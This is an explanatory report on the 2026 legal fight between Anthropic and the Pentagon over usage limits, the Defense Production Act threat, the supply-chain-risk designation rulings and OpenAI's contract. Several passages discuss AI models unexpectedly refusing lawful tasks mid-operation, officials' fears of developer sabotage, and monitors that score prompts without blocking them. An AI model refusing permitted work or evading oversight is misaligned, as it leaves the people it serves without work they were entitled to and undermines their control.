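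The commercial version of Claude has all of these protections, but Claude Gov, the version for national-security users that the department has used since March 2025, has fewer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the differences as undisputed facts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a defence contractor, it cannot change the model or shut it down. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

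That left Anthropic relying on the usage policy, which Lin calls "a purely contractual limit" because the company had no technical means of enforcing it. By contrast, when the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude in 2025, the model itself refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

Anthropic's policy for the department was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The department did not treat these prohibitions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting,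 and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From the first demand to the refusal

The Pentagon made the demand in autumn 2025, while it was discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its three million military and civilian staff. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, argued about those two restrictions by email and exchanged drafts of the contract.

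Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then extended the demand to every supplier on 9 January. His AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) requires "any lawful use" language in all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from models that do not reliably do what people intend.

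An "any lawful use" clause replaces the developer's list of prohibited uses with whatever the law prohibits. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, notes that this shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. The protection that remains depends on the extent of existing law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, traces the whole dispute to the absence of substantive rules from Congress on military AI.

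Surveillance law also has gaps. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A capable model could combine these records, which reveal little individually, into a picture of any person's life. An agency could do this for huge numbers of people and might well stay within the law.

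Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was also there, and the government does not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats on the day of the meeting.

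Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. He wrote that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. He rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He added that if the department preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help it switch and keep its models available in the meantime. Hegseth announced the designation the next day.

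### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Title I lets him require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritise them over other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, he can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

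Administrations regularly use the Defense Production Act's priority power, but they have barely used its allocation power since the Korean War. The Act does not let the government simply seize a model. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Hegseth might have been making either of two demands, and the law treats them differently. If the department only wanted to remove the usage limits from the contract, it could argue that it was buying the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument clearly wins, but that the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

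An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly oblige a company to make something it does not normally supply. The regulations let a company refuse an order for such an item unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge rejected one of those attempts, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would have had a better case.

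An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that the government had never used the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

An order that only removed the contract terms would have changed little in the short run. The department already had Claude on its systems, and Anthropic could neither see nor stop a prohibited use. Officials needed Anthropic's agreement mainly to use Claude for the two excluded purposes without breaking a contract. They also needed its cooperation to get the next model, and this was probably Anthropic's main leverage, since Hegseth wanted each new model within 30 days.

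The threat could work even if the legal theory was weak. Because defying an order carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and go straight to court. The administration never issued an order, and by 27 February it had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation, according to Lawfare. As a result, no judge has decided whether the Act applies to a usage policy.

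A bill to renew the Act would make the threat harder to repeat. The bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would confine the President's priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A contract dispute would not qualify by itself, although a President could declare an emergency to gain the power. Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September, but EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported that Trump was still invoking it on 22 October, to expand oil production and refining.

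### Whether the two threats contradict each other

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one labels Anthropic a security risk and the other labels Claude essential to national security. Rozenshtein also found them hard to reconcile. Lin took the threat to use the Defense Production Act as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models.

The government can reasonably reply that a product can be essential while its supplier is a risk, and that the risk grows as the customer becomes more dependent. A country that buys most of its gas from an unfriendly neighbour, for example, may reasonably try to force the neighbour to honour its contracts, or look for gas elsewhere. Hegseth likewise threatened either to make the supplier drop its conditions or to get rid of the supplier. The federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld one version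 of the designation in September, took the government's worry about the supplier seriously. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what officials feared. If they feared that Anthropic's terms would obstruct them, an order removing the terms would have solved the problem. If they feared sabotage, the order would have made things worse by forcing a company they distrusted to keep supplying models for intelligence and military systems. The two threats are therefore consistent as ways to remove two contract terms, but not as a response to suspected sabotage.

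The appeals court had a different concern, that a model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation because of how Anthropic trained it. That could happen even if Anthropic wished the military well, and it is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before relying on it. But deleting two lines from a usage policy would not prevent such a refusal, because it would result from the model's training rather than the contract.

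### A veto or a warning

Hegseth's basic objection was that no company should hold a veto over military decisions. His side's best evidence is Michael's account to the court of a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to ask a company for permission.

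Even without the telephone call, somebody has to decide how much surveillance is "mass" surveillance and how small a human role makes a weapon fully autonomous, and neither is obvious. A commander who has to guess how a supplier interprets these limits may avoid uses that the contract allows.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But he identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

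Anthropic accepts that the department makes military decisions, but argues that a manufacturer may state what its product cannot safely do. In January Amodei told Michael that the company based its proposed limits on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's operations. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. On this view, Anthropic had no veto, because a customer who disliked the limits could buy another model.

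This argument suits the limit on weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic has trained and tested Claude, and it probably knows more than any general about how the model fails. Whether the state should compile files on its citizens from purchased data is a political question, and a software company has no special expertise in it. Anthropic did also offer a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Amodei's main objection applied even to surveillance that worked as intended. That is a moral objection rather than a safety warning, though a supplier can respectably refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong.

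Even on weapons, Anthropic wanted the department to promise to stay within the model's limits, which is more than a warning. A truck manufacturer only states a maximum load, and an army that exceeds it in an emergency takes the consequences. The department could fairly have answered that it would do its own testing and bear the responsibility.

It is unclear how much either limit would have hindered the military. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, neither had held up the armed forces' use of its models. The weapons limit was more relevant to the military's actual plans. One project in Hegseth's January strategy would use AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it.

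### The terms OpenAI accepted

By late February Anthropic was isolated. Rozenshtein wrote that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. On 27 February, the day of the deadline, Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement for classified systems. The Intercept (2026) quotes him as saying that the agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, but tells readers not to expect any proof.

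OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is much narrower than Anthropic's. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the contract's clause does not prohibit using the models to direct it independently. The department writes many of those rules itself.

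OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The contract passages it has published do not clearly support this, because they specify a dated version of only one policy, a 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons.

The surveillance terms became stronger after a few days. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass domestic surveillance was "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI published an addition to the contract barring the department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. That covers Amodei's example almost exactly. The prohibition is still limited to "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover information an agency gathers as a by-product of other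 activities. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

OpenAI relies more on technology than on the contract's wording. It runs the models only in the cloud, operates its own safeguards and has staff with security clearances working with the government. It says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the contract does not allow. This restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but perhaps less of one for a weapon that stays online. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

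| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | General safety training | A version tailored to national-security users | Models keep their safety training |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect misuse and sometimes block it | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and block nothing | OpenAI runs and updates them |
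| Terms of use | Full usage policy | Shorter policy that prohibits the two disputed uses | All lawful purposes, with limits tied largely to existing rules |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The facts in Lin's order support that claim for real-time safeguards, but they also make the Pentagon's complaint about vetoes harder to understand. Although Anthropic asked for stricter wording, it could not alter Claude Gov after delivery. OpenAI, which accepted looser wording, kept a safety system that it can change while the military is using the model, so it was better placed to interrupt an operation, if that was what worried officials.

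Officials may have trusted OpenAI more. They may also have cared most about getting "all lawful purposes" into the contract, whatever else it contained. Amodei said the Pentagon had not offered his company a real compromise. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said it had not accepted Anthropic's exceptions "in any meaningful way". OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, and told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic.

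### Project Maven and the choice to leave

Google had a similar conflict with the Pentagon in 2018 over Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google's employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

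Google did not ask to stay on the project and control how analysts used its software, so its case barely raised the question of whether a developer could veto military uses. Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer but exclude two kinds of work. It was also harder to replace because, by Amodei's account, the military was already using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

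A limit on use restricts a customer less than a withdrawal does. Anthropic's limits would have let the Pentagon use Claude for everything except two purposes, while the export order in June took Fable 5 away from every user for every purpose. A limit can lead to a withdrawal if the customer breaks it and the developer ends the contract, as OpenAI says it could do. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the copies of Claude Gov that the Pentagon already had. It could have refused to supply the next model, but Amodei had promised to keep Claude available for as long as a handover required.

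## Supply-chain risk: two statutes and two opposite rulings

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems because somebody might tamper with them. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each one in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled the designation under one statute unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other.

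### What Congress wanted to prevent

The older statute dates from a defence bill that Congress drafted in 2010. Senators worried that computer equipment the Pentagon bought from a global industry might contain hidden malicious code. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute, now 10 U.S.C. 3252 ("section 3252" below), covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons.

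The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave the heads of federal agencies a similar power over the information technology they buy, codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713 ("section 4713"). Anyone contesting an exclusion under section 4713 must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

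| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
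| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Required in advance, unless the agency has urgent national security reasons to delay it |
| What it reaches | The Pentagon's national security systems and items bought for them | Information technology that the agency buys, directly or through contractors |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |

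The government normally has to let a company respond before barring it from federal contracts. Congress left that step out of section 3252, presumably because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no constitutional right to a hearing. Before March, the Pentagon had never used the section in this way against an American AI developer. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

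### From the president's post to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, President Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. that day to accept "all lawful uses". Trump gave the Department of War and others that depended on the technology six months to stop using it. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the changeover.

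A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and said he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from hosting Claude for a bank, and a firm that made boots for the army from using Claude to write its invoices.

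Agencies started to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Officials prepared the formal justification afterwards. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, completed a four-page memorandum on the risk. He wrote that it had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat, and gave four reasons:

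- Anthropic insisted on terms that were stricter than the law.
- It wanted an approval role in military operations.
- It had become hostile in the press.
- Its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit press reports that identified the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

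Hegseth made the formal determination under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael also sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". The department's chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. The California court dates this order to 5 March and the D.C. Circuit to 6 March.

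### The California case

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the two posts and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. She left the department free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything in a 59-page summary judgment, which a judge can give without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

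**Retaliation for speech.** The First Amendment bars officials from punishing someone for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that Anthropic's statements about a contract negotiation were not protected. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been arguing publicly about how the state should use powerful AI, which concerns everyone, not just the parties to a contract.

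She relied mainly on what officials had written to determine their motive. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum is probably more damaging to the government, because it was supposed to be the security analysis. He cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as something that had increased the risk, but hostility in the press is poor evidence that a company will sabotage its own product.

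The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The department had accepted the same limits for two years, the private talks had stayed respectful, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Government lawyers had also told her that the department feared hidden changes to future models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

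Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. The rule comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for writing to a newspaper. It lets a court weigh the government's practical needs against the speech. Lin held that the rule did not apply because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies go far beyond what a customer does. She added that the government would have lost even if the rule had applied.

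**Lack of due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires officials to tell a company what they hold against it, and hear its answer, before they take away a legal right. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work, and the government had publicly called it a danger to the country. Lin relied on *Hesai*, an 18 August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let the lidar maker Hesai respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

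A hearing could have corrected a basic mistake in Anthropic's case. Michael had written that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic cannot access the military's copies of the model. By the summer the government had stopped claiming that it could, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, so there was no emergency to excuse the lack of notice.

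**Excess of statutory authority.** The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. They asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. She refused because he had never withdrawn the ban and law firms were warning clients about it.

Michael had argued that the designation was justified because Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto", which met the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. Lin read that definition as covering covert attacks by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to committees did not. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who heads research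 and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin found the designation arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act because the official reasons did not fit the evidence. Hegseth had announced his conclusion on a Friday, and Michael supplied the reasons one business day later. Michael's account then changed. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates.

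Lin also pointed to how the government treated Anthropic after the designation. Michael sent his "very close" email just after describing Anthropic as hostile and its technology as an unacceptable threat. Without that description, the email would prove little, because a buyer may keep bargaining with a supplier it dislikes. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was reportedly using the model. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

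Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because its passing mentions of several procurement statutes were not enough to show a constitutional violation. She dismissed the claims against bodies that had taken no part, such as the Federal Reserve. On a separate claim about unauthorised agency orders, she ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because Anthropic had not shown that they had made final decisions.

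Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government's measures returned. As in March, Lin did not require the department to buy Claude.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an important supplier "reserves control" over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, and filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case. His point is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin allowed, but a weaker one for a boycott that the government's own lawyers would not defend. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's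 Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, supports the ruling and criticises officials for denouncing a business on social media with flimsy claims about security.

### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. In a four-page statement, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

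MeriTalk explained that defence contractors still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, because only one of the two designations had been blocked and the other was in force. Contractors could use Claude for unrelated work, and Anthropic could continue to sell to other agencies.

Henderson had joined the April order, but she was openly sceptical of the government at the hearing on 19 May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as saying that she saw no evidence of malice and that the designation was "a spectacular overreach by the department". Katsas pressed Anthropic's lawyer hard, and in September he wrote the opinion against the company. Rao joined the opinion and Henderson dissented.

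#### How the majority read the statute

The main dispute was over the meaning of two verbs. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model to deny a function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble" but wrote that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

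Anthropic argued that it has no back door or remote switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". His argument is better than the one in Michael's memorandum because it does not depend on Anthropic having access to a model it has already delivered. The department will need new versions, and its tests may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions.

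But the same argument applies to every developer. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some tasks, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. If ordinary safety training is enough to meet the definition, the Secretary can choose which AI suppliers to call a risk. Anthropic stood out because it would not accept the contract term.

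The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor. That is a practical reason for a broad exclusion from the department's work, but the same reasoning would make it fairly easy to skip the search for milder measures in most cases.

#### Notice and free speech

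Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The majority held that any mistake in doing so had done no harm. On 19 March the department sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting material, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Katsas reasoned that an earlier hearing would not have helped Anthropic, since its reply had not changed Hegseth's decision. He also held that due process was not violated, because the need to act quickly allowed the department to hear Anthropic after excluding it.

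That reasoning makes it risky for a supplier to use a late chance to respond, though staying silent would give up its best opportunity to change the Secretary's mind. If the response fails, the government can argue that the missing hearing made no difference. But an official who has already announced a "final" decision on social media, as Hegseth had, may be harder to persuade than one who is still undecided.

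On free speech, the majority agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but Katsas found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument, which relies on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still awarded it a large contract. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the department kept negotiating, and it acted only after he rejected the contract term.

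#### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. Judges often interpret a general word in a list by looking at the words around it, and Congress had put "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company does not deceive anyone by announcing its restrictions and writing them into a contract.

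She also warned that a company replacing Anthropic would know it could either accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion violated the First Amendment. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition, when she thought it did not.

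The majority's reading has some support in the text. The same list includes "extract data", which does not always imply malice, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item. But Henderson's reading fits a law about supply-chain security better. Almost every software company restricts how its product is used, for example by limiting the number of users, and it would be strange if Congress had made all of them potential national security risks.

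*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies that supported Anthropic in the case, says the ruling could allow a protection against foreign spying to be used to coerce suppliers. CCIA's members sell technology to the government, so they have a direct interest in controlling their contract terms.

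### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. That section covers the risk that "an adversary" may subvert a product. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" one, so it applies to more companies and perhaps to more conduct. Lin also could not have set aside the section 4713 designation, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges under that section.

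The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed the designation, Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude and bar its contractors from using it on Pentagon work. It is much harder to see why the dispute required the Treasury to drop Claude, or a defence company to stop using it for civilian customers.

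The two courts also had different records before them. Lin considered Michael's email and sworn statements from Anthropic staff about how the technology works, partly as evidence of bad faith. The D.C. Circuit could consider the department's later notice and refusal to reconsider, so it could treat the lack of an early hearing as harmless.

Both courts said they owed the executive deference on national security, but they applied it differently. Lin asked whether officials had given any concrete reason to suspect sabotage and found none, so she had little to defer to. The majority in Washington thought the department's predictions about its own systems deserved "more deference", and that harsh words on social media are seldom a sound basis for judging whether a government decision is lawful. The difference matters most when there is little evidence, because a judge who defers to a prediction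 does not ask for proof that the feared event was likely.

Despite these differences, the two rulings still conflict to some extent over free speech. Both courts had the posts, the ultimatum and Michael's memorandum, but the judges disagreed about what had caused the designation. The majority's timeline is strong evidence against the idea that officials punished Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is weaker evidence against Lin's narrower finding that they punished the company for taking this dispute to the public, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement on 26 February, and it is unclear from the dates which angered officials more.

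Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government's case more than Lin acknowledged. He issued it two days before Amodei's statement, and he demanded that Anthropic accept the term, not that it stop talking to the press. But newspapers were already covering the dispute by then, and Michael later counted the publicity as part of the risk. Most likely, Anthropic's refusal triggered the exclusion, and anger at its public stance made the punishment broader. That would fit the results of both cases, though neither court described it that way.

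### The government as a buyer

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Lin repeatedly said that it could end its contracts with Anthropic through the normal procedures, but she would not allow officials to use a purchasing dispute to cut a company off from the rest of the government and from private customers. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can also keep a developer's model out of other companies' work for the military because the developer enforces limits that the Pentagon dislikes.

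The designation may influence a developer's other customers. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries after the February announcements, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade groups told Lin that their members were struggling to decide what to do about products they had already built with Anthropic's help. Because the US government buys so much, it can therefore put pressure on a release decision without controlling it directly.

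Neither court considered whether the government may stop a developer from releasing a model to the public. Sections 3252 and 4713 concern what the government buys, and Claude stayed on sale to the public throughout. Another department, acting under other laws, issued the export order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Even if the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of risk survives, it would not let the Secretary of War order a developer to withdraw a model from ordinary customers.

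### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have filed briefs in support, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. Rozenshtein had backed Anthropic in a brief earlier in the case.

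Full courts rarely rehear cases, but the full D.C. Circuit may rehear this one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that it probably would, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At a rehearing, the judges would reconsider Henderson's reading of the statute. If they refuse to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

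The California case could also go further, as the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, only until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny reports that *WIRED* expects years of appeals over both rulings. Meanwhile, the section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it.

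## Prior restraint: older fights over dangerous information and what they imply for models

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before anyone publishes it. American courts treat it as worse than punishing a speaker afterwards, because by then the speaker has been heard. If a model or its answers count as speech, the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 may have been a prior restraint, which the government would have found very hard to defend. The courts have not ruled on this for any AI model, but they have considered similar questions about newspapers, bomb designs, encryption programs and computer files for making guns.

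### The burden on the government

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for the newspapers. In a three-paragraph joint opinion, they repeated that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity and found that the government had not overcome it.

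The justices wrote separate opinions, so there is no single test. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart was convinced that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that printing them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice White stressed that Congress had not authorised an order blocking publication, and added that the newspapers might still be prosecuted after publishing. The majority needed the votes of Stewart and White, so the ruling leaves some room for a restraint that Congress has approved.

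The *Times* had already run several instalments when a court stopped it from publishing more. An order can therefore be a prior restraint even after publication has begun, because it blocks material that has not yet been published. This matters for Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

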